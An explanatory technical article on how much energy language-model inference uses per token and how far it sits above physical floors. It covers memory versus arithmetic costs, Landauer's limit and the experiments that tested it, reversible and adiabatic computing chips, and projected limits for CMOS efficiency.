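# The minimum energy of neural network inference, and chips with the model's weights built in

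## Where the energy goes when a chip runs a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Inference means running the trained network to get an output. The language models behind chatbots read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one. Processing each token uses electrical energy, practically all of which becomes heat. The known laws of physics would allow the same computation with far less energy. Published estimates of how much less differ by orders of magnitude, partly because researchers count different things.

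One proposal for getting closer to the minimum energy is to hardwire the model's weights, fixing them permanently in the chip's physical structure during manufacturing. How much energy this could save depends on how chips use energy now.

### From weights to a token

A language model keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. When a token comes in, the software looks up a list of a few thousand numbers that represents it, and this list passes through several dozen layers of the network. The numbers that the chip computes anew for each input are called activations. Within a layer, the chip multiplies the list by matrices of weights. To get each number in the new list, it multiplies every number in the old list by its own weight and adds up the results. Multiplying one activation by one weight and adding the result to a running sum is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. Hardware makers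 count it as two floating-point operations, one multiplication and one addition. Each weight takes part in roughly one MAC per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion MACs, or 16 billion operations, per token.

Attention lets each layer draw on earlier text. For every token, the layer computes two more lists of activations, a key and a value. It then compares the new token with the keys of all the earlier tokens and blends their values in proportion to the match. To avoid recomputing old keys and values, the chip stores them in a KV cache, which it rereads for each new token. After the last layer, the chip multiplies the list of activations by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

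A request has two phases. In prefill the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together, and in decode it generates the reply one token at a time. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill and memory speed usually limits decode, according to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025). Long replies make the memory problem worse. The decode formula in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) gives about 375,000 rereadings of a cached token for a 500-token reply to a 500-token prompt, and about a million for a 1,000-token reply to the same prompt.

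### The energy account

The cost of a token is a sum of three parts:

energy per token = (operations × energy per operation) + (bits moved × energy per bit) + leakage and overhead

Leakage is the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle. Overhead includes control circuits, power conversion and cooling. These small energies are measured in picojoules (pJ, 10^-12 joules), femtojoules (fJ, 10^-15 joules) and attojoules (aJ, 10^-18 joules). The scale of thermal energy at room temperature, kT, is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules, or about 0.004 aJ.

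The energy needed to move a bit depends on where it is stored. Most models run on GPUs, general-purpose parallel processors that load the weights from memory. SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is fast but takes up a lot of room. DRAM is much denser and sits off the processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked in layers and mounted right beside the processor, and data-centre GPUs normally keep both the weights and the KV cache there. Mask ROM is read-only memory whose contents are set by the pattern printed on the chip during manufacturing.

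Models differ in size by a factor of a thousand, so joules per token are hard to compare. A better measure is energy per weight used, which is the energy per token divided by the number of weights active for that token. Each active weight needs about one MAC, so this figure can be compared directly with the energy of a MAC. A model with 8 billion weights that takes one joule per token uses 125 pJ per weight. Most models use every weight for every token, but mixture-of-experts models choose a fraction of their weights for each token, and only that fraction counts.

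### What an operation and a bit cost

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists typical energy figures from earlier literature. A 16-bit operation uses about 150 fJ, sending one bit across a chip uses 600 fJ, and reading one bit from DRAM uses about 5 pJ. Reading a 16-bit weight from DRAM therefore uses as much energy as about 530 16-bit operations.

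NVIDIA introduced the H100 GPU in 2022, and most published measurements still use it. Its specification lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a rate that relies on skipping multiplications by zero. Without skipping, the rate is 989 trillion. The chip draws up to 700 watts, which at that rate is 0.7 pJ per operation, or 1.4 pJ per MAC. The 0.7 pJ per operation is nearly five times the 150 fJ in the 2023 list, because the 700 watts also power the wires, the control logic and the memory.

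The best public measurement of memory power is in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which tested three NVIDIA H200s, successors to the H100 with a newer generation of memory, HBM3E. When the GPUs ran a program that did little but read data, the memory drew 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's power budget, and delivered 4.52 terabytes a second. That is 6.9 pJ per bit, or 110 pJ for a 16-bit weight. Fetching a weight from HBM therefore takes almost 80 times as much energy as using it once.

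Other published figures for the same quantities differ by a factor of two or three, mostly because authors include different things in them.

| Cost | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operation, H100 | 0.52 pJ | The arithmetic units, from measurements that Vartziotis and colleagues adopt |
| 16-bit operation, H100 | 0.7 pJ | The whole chip at its rated peak |
| 16-bit operation, H100 | about 1.0 pJ | The whole chip, as Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026), in *RPU*, measured it on large matrix multiplications |
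| One bit from HBM3E | 3.4 pJ | The memory stack alone, a published figure that Adiletta and colleagues cite |
| One bit from HBM3E | 6.9 pJ | All the memory power that the GPU reports, standby included |
| One bit from HBM, H100 | 11.7 pJ | The coefficient that Vartziotis and colleagues adopt for HBM access |

Since 2023 the energy used for arithmetic, already the smaller part of the total, has fallen, while the larger part has hardly changed. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs of its current generation, Vera Rubin, at 160 billion billion 16-bit operations a second. That is 0.63 pJ per operation for the entire site, a little less than the H100 chip needs on its own. Narrower numbers bring a larger gain. In a 4-bit format the same site is rated at 2,000 billion billion operations a second, or 0.05 pJ each.

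Memory is not improving as much. Olgun and colleagues model the next generation, HBM4, at 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit, about the same as HBM3E. Samsung claims in *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* that HBM4 is 40% more power-efficient than HBM3E, which would bring the energy down to 4 or 5 pJ per bit. Both figures may be right, because the model changes the voltages and speeds but keeps the currents of older chips, while Samsung also moved to a finer manufacturing process. Using the modelled figure, fetching a 4-bit weight takes about 270 times as much energy as a 4-bit MAC at the Rubin site's rated peak. The H100's ratio at 16 bits was under 80.

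### Why real serving falls short of the peak

The figure of 1.4 pJ per MAC applies only when every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. The H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, which is 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights, and it can perform 495 trillion MACs in the same second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the chip must use each weight it fetches about 300 times. In decode, it does this by serving many requests as a batch, so that they share one fetch of the weights. However, large batches slow each reply, and each request adds its own KV cache, so the memory fills up.

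Adiletta and colleagues measured four H100 GPUs running a model with 70 billion weights, with 32 requests at a time, prompts of 16,000 tokens and replies of 2,000. The GPUs drew 90% of their rated power during prefill but only 34% during decode. They also used only 32% of their peak memory bandwidth during decode, even though memory bandwidth is supposed to be the bottleneck. The matrices on each GPU were too small to stream efficiently, and starting each piece of work and passing results between GPUs took up much of the time. In separate tests of single matrix multiplications, each operation at small batches used 10 to 1,000 times the 1.0 pJ it used when the chip was fully busy.

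A well-run server does much better than that. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on H100s and newer B200s under production-style conditions. Their lowest result for Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, was 0.151 joules per generated token, in ordinary conversation on one B200 with batches of up to 512 requests. That is 4.7 pJ per weight used, more than three times the H100's ideal. When the same model reasoned at length through hard problems, the KV cache grew so large that only 128 requests fitted into memory, and the energy per token rose to 0.312 joules, or 9.8 pJ per weight used.

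Energy savings are also smaller in practice than on paper. The H100's rated speed doubles when it goes from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit versions of models used a median of only 11% less energy at batches of 65 to 256. At batches of 8 to 16 they used 30% more, because converting between formats adds work and the faster units are idle more of the time. Similarly, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen 3 30B A3B activates 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, about a tenth as many as the 32-billion-weight model uses. It used only 3.56 times less energy per token, so its energy per active weight was about three times higher.

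Joules per token can mislead because a longer reply spreads a fixed amount of energy over more tokens, which lowers the figure while the energy of the whole request rises (*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, 2026). Estimates of how the total divides between arithmetic and memory also call for caution. Vartziotis and colleagues conclude that arithmetic dominates at short and moderate lengths, but they assume six operations per weight per token, the usual allowance for training, whereas inference needs about two. Their totals for a standard request still come within 5 to 27% of measured ones, but this is weak support for the split because they fitted the memory terms to what remained of those same measurements after subtracting the arithmetic.

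Nearly all these numbers also cover only the GPU. Chung and colleagues put accelerators at 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, so their 4.7 pJ per weight used would be roughly 7 to 9 pJ for the whole building.

### Four questions about the floor

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip with hardwired weights, gives a worked example for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. Reading all of them from the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops, at 20 pJ per bit, takes 2.24 joules per token. The paper calls this an "insurmountable lower bound". The figure is correct for a machine that serves one request at a time from that kind of memory, but a different arrangement can use less energy. Qwen 3 32B has more than four times as many weights and ran on a fifteenth of that energy per token.

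The literature describes at least four kinds of energy floor. The most general is the minimum energy that the laws of physics require for a given computation on any machine. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, the Landauer limit of about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per random bit, but a machine that erased nothing could in principle avoid it.

Ordinary logic erases information. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, and the output doesn't always determine the inputs. The minimum energy of irreversible logic therefore depends on how many bits a circuit discards on the way to the answer, so two circuits that compute the same thing can have different minimums.

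How efficient CMOS chips could become depends on engineering as well as physics. CMOS is the transistor technology used in nearly all digital chips. Its transistors must hold their state reliably despite thermal noise, and its wires must charge and discharge. Ho and colleagues restrict their estimate to processors that are digital and mostly irreversible, represent data by electric charge, and separate memory from logic. Strictly speaking, their estimate doesn't cover chips that compute with analog currents, which aren't digital, or chips with hardwired weights, which don't separate memory from logic.

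Finally, the minimum for a complete serving system must also include the energy used by the KV cache, idle circuits, links between chips and cooling. In the Qwen measurement, the MAC accounts for about 1.4 pJ of the 4.7 pJ per weight used, even at the H100's energy per MAC, and a weight fetch shared by 512 requests adds about 0.2 pJ. The other 3 pJ or so goes to processing prompts, reading the KV cache, leakage and circuits waiting for work, and a more efficient multiplier would not reduce it.

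## The cost of erasing a bit, and computing without erasing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that discarding information always produces heat, and calculated the minimum. For a large language model, his result gives a minimum of a few billionths of a joule per token, while today's hardware uses around a joule. This minimum applies only to machines that discard information, though people often quote it as the physical limit on digital inference.

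### Landauer's principle

An operation is logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. Resetting a bit to 0 is the simplest example, because the bit ends up as 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. Overwriting an unknown value is irreversible for the same reason. By Landauer's principle, a logically irreversible operation releases, on average, at least kT ln 2 of heat into its surroundings for every bit of information it loses. At 300 kelvin that is 0.0029 aJ.

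The minimum heat released by erasing a bit can be derived from the second law of thermodynamics and a memory with two states. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives it for a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier, where the left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. If the particle is equally likely to be in either well, its entropy is k ln 2, which is Boltzmann's constant times the logarithm of the number of equally likely states. A reset puts the particle in the left well wherever it started, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. By the second law, the total entropy of the particle and its surroundings can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. The argument doesn't depend on what the memory is made of,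 so it also applies to a magnet or a charged wire.

Information here means entropy, which can be less than the number of physical bits. An AND gate with two random inputs takes in 2 bits of entropy. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so the output has 0.81 bits of entropy and the gate loses the other 1.19 bits. A bit that is always 0 has no entropy, so resetting it need not use any energy.

The kT ln 2 figure also assumes that the particle has equal room in both states. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment with a silica bead in two unequal wells, where the average work of erasure can fall below kT ln 2. A bead that ends up in the larger well has more possible positions, which offsets part of the lost entropy. The reduction doesn't accumulate, because pushing the bead back into the smaller well to write the other value takes correspondingly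 more work.

The principle also resolves the puzzle of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that watches gas molecules and opens a small door to let the fast ones through in one direction. This creates a temperature difference that could drive an engine, apparently without using any energy. But the demon has to record what it sees, and it must eventually clear its memory to keep going. Clearing it takes at least as much energy as the sorting gained, so the demon cannot break the second law.

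### Testing the limit with a bead in water

Nobody tested the principle directly for about fifty years, because the heat is too small for an ordinary thermometer to measure. In 2012, a group at the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon published the first direct test. The group filmed a microscopic particle and calculated the heat from its path and the forces on it. Bérut and colleagues later described the test in full.

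The researchers held a silica bead, 2 micrometres across, in water with a laser that jumped 10,000 times a second between two points about a micrometre apart, creating two potential wells. At high laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT, and the bead would cross it by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water cell sideways at a steadily increasing speed, so that the drag of the water pushed the bead towards the chosen well, before stopping the cell and raising the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead 502 times a second, and they calculated the heat by multiplying the drag force by the bead's velocity. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times.

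Slower erasure released less heat. The measurements fitted a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the duration of the push. The constant was 0.72 kT, against the predicted limit of 0.693 kT, and each measurement was uncertain by about 0.15 kT. With a 10-second push, the fitted heat was about 1.5 kT, or about twice the limit. The limit applies only to the average over many runs, so some single runs released less than that, and in a few the bead absorbed heat because random motion of the water had pushed it.

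There are some weak points in the measurement. The bead sometimes finished in the wrong well, and an unreliable erasure has a lower limit. If it succeeds with probability p, the limit is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.49 kT at 95% success and only 0.19 kT at 80%. The team chose forces that succeeded at least 95% of the time, and then averaged only the successful runs to approximate a perfect erasure. They also didn't measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which their simulations put at about a tenth of the limit. As a check they took one setting that succeeded about 80% of the time and averaged all of its runs. The result was 0.26 kT, still above the limit of 0.19 kT for that success rate.

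*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) reports a cleaner version, in which a feedback system tracked the particle and pushed it as if the wells were real. In both experiments the average heat approached kT ln 2 as erasure slowed, according to the review *Irreversible entropy production, from quantum to classical* (2020). Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, describes two more tests in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019). One confirmed the principle for a single atom. The other moved charge through a resistor without erasing any known information, and lost much less energy than kT ln 2. This last result matters most for computing because it supports the claim that the minimum applies to erasure and not to every operation on a bit.

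The energy figures from all of these experiments include only the heat from the particle or the charge, although the lasers, cameras and computers around them used far more energy.

### Why real erasure costs more

Speed is one reason that erasing a bit produces more than the minimum heat. Dragging a bead through water twice as fast takes twice the force over the same distance, so friction produces twice the heat. In Bérut and colleagues' experiment, the extra heat was 8.15 kT divided by the duration of the erasure in seconds. The constant is much smaller for smaller and faster systems, but the extra heat is still inversely proportional to the duration, as it is for electric charge moving through a wire.

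Reliability also requires a higher barrier, because a bead behind a low one can hop back out. In simulations of the Lyon procedure, a barrier of 8 kT gave about 94% success and one of 15 kT about 99%. Chips that perform hundreds of trillions of operations a second need far smaller error rates, so the signals that represent 0 and 1 must differ by many more kT. A large signal need not waste energy if the circuit can recover it after use, but ordinary logic doesn't. According to *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, charge can return to the power supply only along a conducting path, and no such path exists unless the circuit undoes the computation that set the bit. A gate that discards its inputs can't do that, so it loses "switching-scale energy rather than Landauer-scale energy", meaning the entire energy of the signal.

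At plausible values for a modern chip, a wire with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad charged to 0.7 volts stores 245 aJ of energy. This is about 85,000 times the Landauer limit, and an ordinary gate turns all of it into heat when it discharges the wire.

A third source of loss is a mismatch between the data and the hardware, which *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) analyses. Every physical process wastes the least energy on some particular input distribution and more on any other. For example, if a reset procedure designed for random bits is applied to a bit that is always 0, lowering the barrier lets the particle wander into both wells, and pushing it back releases kT ln 2 of heat although the bit carried no information. The activations in a neural network are far from random, so hardware that treats them as random would constantly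 waste energy this way.

### Counting erasures in a language model

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, applies Landauer's limit to ordinary digital inference. He counts two floating-point operations per active weight per token and assumes that each discards 16 bits:

energy per token = 2 × weights × 16 × kT ln 2

For a model with 65 billion weights, this comes to 2.1 trillion bits and about 6 nanojoules (6 × 10^-9 joules) per token, against roughly 1 joule in practice. Per weight used, the calculated energy is 0.09 aJ, while the energy used in practice is about 15 pJ, or 170 million times more. The best measurement of Qwen 3 32B is 4.7 pJ per weight used, 50 million times the calculated value.

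The figure of 16 bits per operation is a convention, and it could arguably be higher or lower. A standard circuit for multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers contains 256 AND gates and about 240 small adders. If each of them erased about one bit, a multiplication would erase around 500 bits, and the minimum would rise to about 1.4 aJ per weight. But a 16-bit number usually carries less than 16 bits of information. D'Ambrosia and colleagues derive that a number drawn from a bell curve and stored in floating-point format has an entropy about 2.5 bits greater than its precision. The standard 16-bit format has a precision of 11 bits, so such a number carries about 13.5 bits of information.

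The more serious question is whether an operation has to erase anything at all. D'Ambrosia and colleagues look only at what goes into a computation and what comes out. For a machine that takes an input, keeps the output and resets everything else, the minimum is

kT ln 2 × (entropy of the input − entropy of the output)

whatever happens in between. They apply this to the smallest possible model, a line through the origin, whose only weight is its slope. Inference multiplies the input by the slope. Anyone who knows the slope and the output can divide to get the input back, so the two have the same entropy and the minimum is close to zero.

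Their result may not hold exactly in practice, because two different inputs can round to the same output, which loses a little information. They also expect a nonzero minimum energy for models with many weights, where the input usually can't be recovered from the output. For example, a sum of 8 could have come from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6.

For a whole language model, however, the same formula gives a tiny number. A vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens allows at most 17 bits per token, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 17,000 bits. Erasing the entire prompt would take at most 5 × 10^-17 joules at the Landauer limit, a hundred million times less than Tkachenko's 6 nanojoules for a single token. If the server keeps the conversation, it doesn't lose even this information. The number of weights doesn't affect the result, because the weights stay the same and carry no new information from one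 token to the next.

The 6-nanojoule figure results from a choice to discard 16 bits at every operation, so it isn't a physical limit on language models. Tkachenko himself attributes the Landauer energy to memory with two long-lived states, and a different kind of machine could avoid it. Digital machines can avoid it too, but the formula from D'Ambrosia and colleagues doesn't show how because it treats the computation as a single step.

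### Bennett's construction: compute, copy, undo

Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a general method for computing without erasing in 1973. It first requires logic gates that lose no information. A Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. Gates of this type can carry out any computation.

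They leave a mess, however. Every step keeps the bits that an ordinary gate would have thrown away, and by the end the machine has filled its memory with intermediate results. Erasing them would cost as much heat as the reversible gates had saved. Bennett's solution has three stages:

1. Run the computation forwards with reversible gates, keeping all the intermediate results.
2. Copy the answer into a blank part of the memory. This is reversible, because the original is still there and the machine can use it to blank the copy again.
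3. Run the computation backwards. Each step undoes its counterpart until the working memory is blank again.

The machine finishes with the input and the answer without erasing anything. The method doubles the running time and needs enough memory for all the intermediate results. Bennett later showed how to use less memory but more time by undoing the computation in pieces and recomputing parts when they are needed again.

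To run a network with 32 layers, an ordinary chip computes the layers one after another and can overwrite each list of activations as it goes. The simple reversible method stores all 32 lists and takes 63 layer computations, 32 forwards and 31 back. The memory-saving method computes from the start to the middle layer, then from the middle to the end, and then runs the first half backwards to undo the middle result. It splits each of these three steps in the same way until each step is a single layer. It needs room for only 6 lists, but it takes 3^5 = 243 layer computations.

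A language model probably doesn't need to avoid erasing bits between layers, because there are few to erase. One list of 4,096 16-bit activations in each of 32 layers comes to 2.1 million bits per token. Erasing them all at the ordinary switching energy of 245 aJ per bit would use half a nanojoule, and several lists per layer would use a few nanojoules. Nearly all the possible energy savings are in the billions of multiply-accumulates.

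A multiply-accumulate on whole numbers is almost reversible, because the activation and the weight are still there afterwards and subtracting their product restores the old sum. The multiplier also leaves behind partial products and carries, which the circuit can clear by running the multiplier backwards after adding the product to the sum. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, simulated a multiplier that works on Bennett's principle and used its gate-level design to estimate how many bits it would still erase. Rounding and the nonlinear functions between layers discard information, but they act only on the few thousand sums per layer, not on every product.

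### Charging a wire slowly

Reversible logic avoids the minimum energy loss from erasing bits, but to save energy the circuit must also move its charge gradually. When a gate suddenly connects a wire of capacitance C to a supply at voltage V, the supply delivers CV² of energy, but the wire stores only half of it. The other half becomes heat in the transistor's resistance, regardless of its value. Discharging the wire to ground turns the stored half into heat as well.

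Now suppose the supply voltage rises slowly from zero to V over a time t, so that the wire is always nearly at the voltage of the supply. The current is then CV/t. A current I in a resistance R produces I²R of heat per second, and over the time t this adds up to

loss = (CV/t)² × R × t = (2RC/t) × ½CV²

Raising the supply voltage gradually over a time t to charge a wire loses only a fraction 2RC/t of the energy that a sudden switch would waste, provided t is much longer than RC, the wire's natural charging time. Lowering the voltage equally slowly returns most of the energy to the supply. Engineers call this adiabatic charging, and they call the varying supply voltage a power clock because it also times the logic operations.

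If the same 1-femtofarad wire is charged to 0.7 volts through a transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms, RC is 10 picoseconds, and charging over one nanosecond loses 2% of 245 aJ, or 4.9 aJ. Charging over two microseconds would lose less than kT ln 2. This doesn't violate the Landauer limit, because nothing has been erased. But transistors leak. If this one leaks one nanoampere at 0.7 volts, it wastes 0.7 aJ every nanosecond, so charging more slowly eventually increases the total loss.

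| Charging time | Loss in the resistance | Loss from leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 245 aJ | almost none | 245 aJ |
| 1 nanosecond | 4.9 aJ | 0.7 aJ | 5.6 aJ |
| 2.6 nanoseconds | 1.9 aJ | 1.8 aJ | 3.7 aJ |
| 10 nanoseconds | 0.5 aJ | 7 aJ | 7.5 aJ |
| 1 microsecond | 0.005 aJ | 700 aJ | 700 aJ |

This circuit can reduce its energy use at most 66-fold, to about 1,300 times the Landauer limit. That minimum energy varies with the square root of the leakage, so cutting leakage a hundredfold would lower it only tenfold.

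### Chips that recover energy

In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended reducing the energy use of chips with reversible logic, which computes without erasing bits. The US defence research agency DARPA later paid for a test chip. About a dozen programmes have made such chips since then, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026). Nearly all used ordinary inductors outside the chip to store the energy returning from the circuits.

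*An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) describes a chip that Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues built at the University of Edinburgh. It classifies arrows in 8 by 8 black-and-white images as pointing up, down, left or right, using 16 artificial neurons in two layers. Each weight is a capacitor whose size is fixed at manufacture, so the chip is also a small example of hardwired weights. A power clock charges the capacitors whose inputs are 1, and a comparator checks whether the positive or the negative weights produce the higher voltage. The charge then flows back to the supply.

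The five tested chips classified more than 95% of 4,078 images correctly, compared with 98.65% for the same network in software. The weights used 2.1 to 6.8 times less energy than in an equivalent design with conventional charging. However, the conventional design was only simulated, and the energy tests focused on the power supply that drives the weights, while the comparators run on an ordinary supply. The chip also runs at only 1 megahertz, uses an older 130-nanometre process, and does part of its computation in analog.

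Vaire Computing, a start-up founded in London in 2021, wants to build fully digital reversible processors for AI. Its test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with an on-chip power clock. Frank, who now works at Vaire, told Science News that it is the first chip to do this. In August 2025, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to the magazine's article *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

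Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of a report in EE Times, gives recovery factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz in a 22-nanometre process. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy that becomes heat in each cycle, so an ordinary chip has a factor of 1. A factor of F saves a fraction 1 − 1/F of the energy, which is 29% for the adder, in agreement with the magazine's figure, and 44% for the capacitor bank. The adder is the better guide to what reversible logic saves, because the capacitors do no computing.

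These numbers are modest next to theoretical estimates, cited by the science site FirstPrinciples, that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than irreversible ones. For the wire in the table, a 4,000-fold gain would take about 3,700 times less leakage and a charging time of around 160 nanoseconds. Ice River was not an attempt to reach the limit. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* that the team had put most of its effort into the power clock and kept the logic simple, using only shift registers and adders. She said the second chip would concentrate on the logic and aim for competitive speed, power and area. In April 2026 the analyst Jon Peddie still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*. In November 2026 Vaire's website listed no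 measurements from a second chip. The company has said it plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) proposed running standard CMOS gates on Bennett's principle. The supply voltage rises stage by stage and then falls in the reverse order, so each gate still has its inputs when its charge flows back. They found about a tenfold reduction in switching energy using a deliberately pessimistic model of a 32-nanometre process.

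*Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) studies partly reversible gates in a 16-nanometre process at gigahertz speeds. Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than conventional ones, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less. The best power clock had a nearly triangular wave, with no pause at the top.

### Leakage, clocks, silicon and speed

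Leakage limits how slowly a circuit can usefully run, as the table shows. Transistors that leak less switch more slowly or have more resistance, which increases the other loss.

The power clock is a harder problem. A reversible circuit loses little energy, but in every cycle it still needs nearly as much as an ordinary circuit uses, and the power clock has to recover that energy and supply it again. According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, the fundamental question is whether any device can store enough energy at gigahertz rates. A resonator with a quality factor Q loses about 2π/Q of its stored energy per cycle when Q is large. On-chip coils typically have a Q of 10 to 20 and lose roughly a quarter to a half. Returning 99% would take a Q of about 630. The paper proposes inductors that store energy in the motion of the charge carriers rather than mainly in a magnetic field.

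The shape of the wave seems to matter less. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), gates used only about 6% more energy when driven by a realistic oscillator circuit than when driven by an ideal smooth wave.

Reversible circuits also need more silicon. They have extra wires for the bits they keep and take time to undo their work. Vaire says they need "slightly more silicon area" and have a lower top frequency. *RENESIS* calculates the overhead for each circuit, and its software compares this with the energy recovered.

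The usual reply to the speed objection is to run many slow chips in parallel. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one at full speed, and each operation loses a tenth as much energy to resistance. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports this as the main reason to expect reversible computing to suit AI, where much of the work already runs in parallel. Cooler chips can also sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them. Running slow chips in parallel works for the arithmetic within a layer, but it works less well for a conversation, because the layers have to run in order and each token depends on the one before. Chips that are ten times slower can therefore make replies much slower.

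Slower chips also cost more money for the same output. An H100 running at its full 700 watts uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours a year, worth around $500 at 8 cents each, while the chip itself has sold for tens of thousands of dollars. Buying ten times as much silicon to save part of that electricity would be a bad trade unless reversible chips were much cheaper to make. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing more chips together makes up for the slow speed but raises the cost. Reversible chips would make more economic sense where power or cooling, rather than money for chips, limits how much computing a company can install. According to *RENESIS*, the trade suits hardware that stays busy on repetitive work, whereas GPUs spend much of their time during decode waiting.

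For now, the energy saved per token would be small. If every multiply-accumulate on an H100 used 29% less energy, as Ice River's adder did, the energy per operation pair would fall from 1.4 to 1.0 pJ. The Qwen total would fall by 9%, from 4.7 to about 4.3 pJ per weight used. Adiabatic charging could also recover some of the energy spent moving data, because sending bits along wires requires charging the wires, but Ice River tested only a capacitor bank and simple logic.

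## The lowest energy an ordinary digital chip could reach

Nearly every chip that runs neural networks today uses ordinary CMOS logic, which turns all of a signal's energy into heat when the signal changes. For decades manufacturers have reduced that energy by shrinking transistors and lowering the supply voltage. Physical limits will eventually end these reductions, and Ho and colleagues estimated where. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or about 0.21 fJ per operation, which they put at about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. At two operations per weight, this is 0.43 fJ per weight at 4 bits or 6.8 fJ at 16 bits, while the H100 uses 1.4 pJ per weight at its 16-bit peak. The 16-bit figure of 6.8 fJ is still about 75,000 times Tkachenko's count of the Landauer energy.

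### The premises

The estimate adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire stores per volt. The formula has no factor of one half because it covers both charging and discharging the wire. Ho and colleagues gave each input a range. The midpoints of these ranges below are geometric, so the midpoint of 30 and 3,000 is 300.

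| Input | Best case | Midpoint | Worst case | Recent chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 0.03 aJ | 0.17 aJ | 1 aJ | 100 aJ or more for a whole gate |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | about 300 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 picofarads | 0.63 picofarads | 2 picofarads | 2 picofarads |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm | about 240 nm |
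| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.245 V | 0.6 V | 0.7 V |

The energy per switch depends on how reliable the switch must be. An energy barrier holds electrons back in a transistor that is off, but heat occasionally lifts one over it, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. The best case of 0.03 aJ is only about 7 kT, so about one in 1,400 attempts to cross the barrier would succeed. At the range's midpoint of 42 kT, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors and 1.83-gigahertz clock would make about ten errors a second if a tenth of its transistors switched in each cycle. A neural network might tolerate that error rate in its arithmetic, but control circuits could not, so the lower half of the range looks unrealistic for most of a chip.

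Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches per operation from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. It has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, which take 368 transistors. They rounded this down to 300 and assumed that a tenth of them switch per operation, which gives the best case of 30. The worst case of 3,000 assumes ten times as many transistors, to allow for control logic, and that all of them switch.

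The H100 already seems to be near the midpoint. It has 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, and Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic. If a tenth of that third switch, an operation takes about 4,900 switches. A 4-bit multiplier has about a sixteenth as many gates as a 16-bit one, so a 4-bit operation would take about 300.

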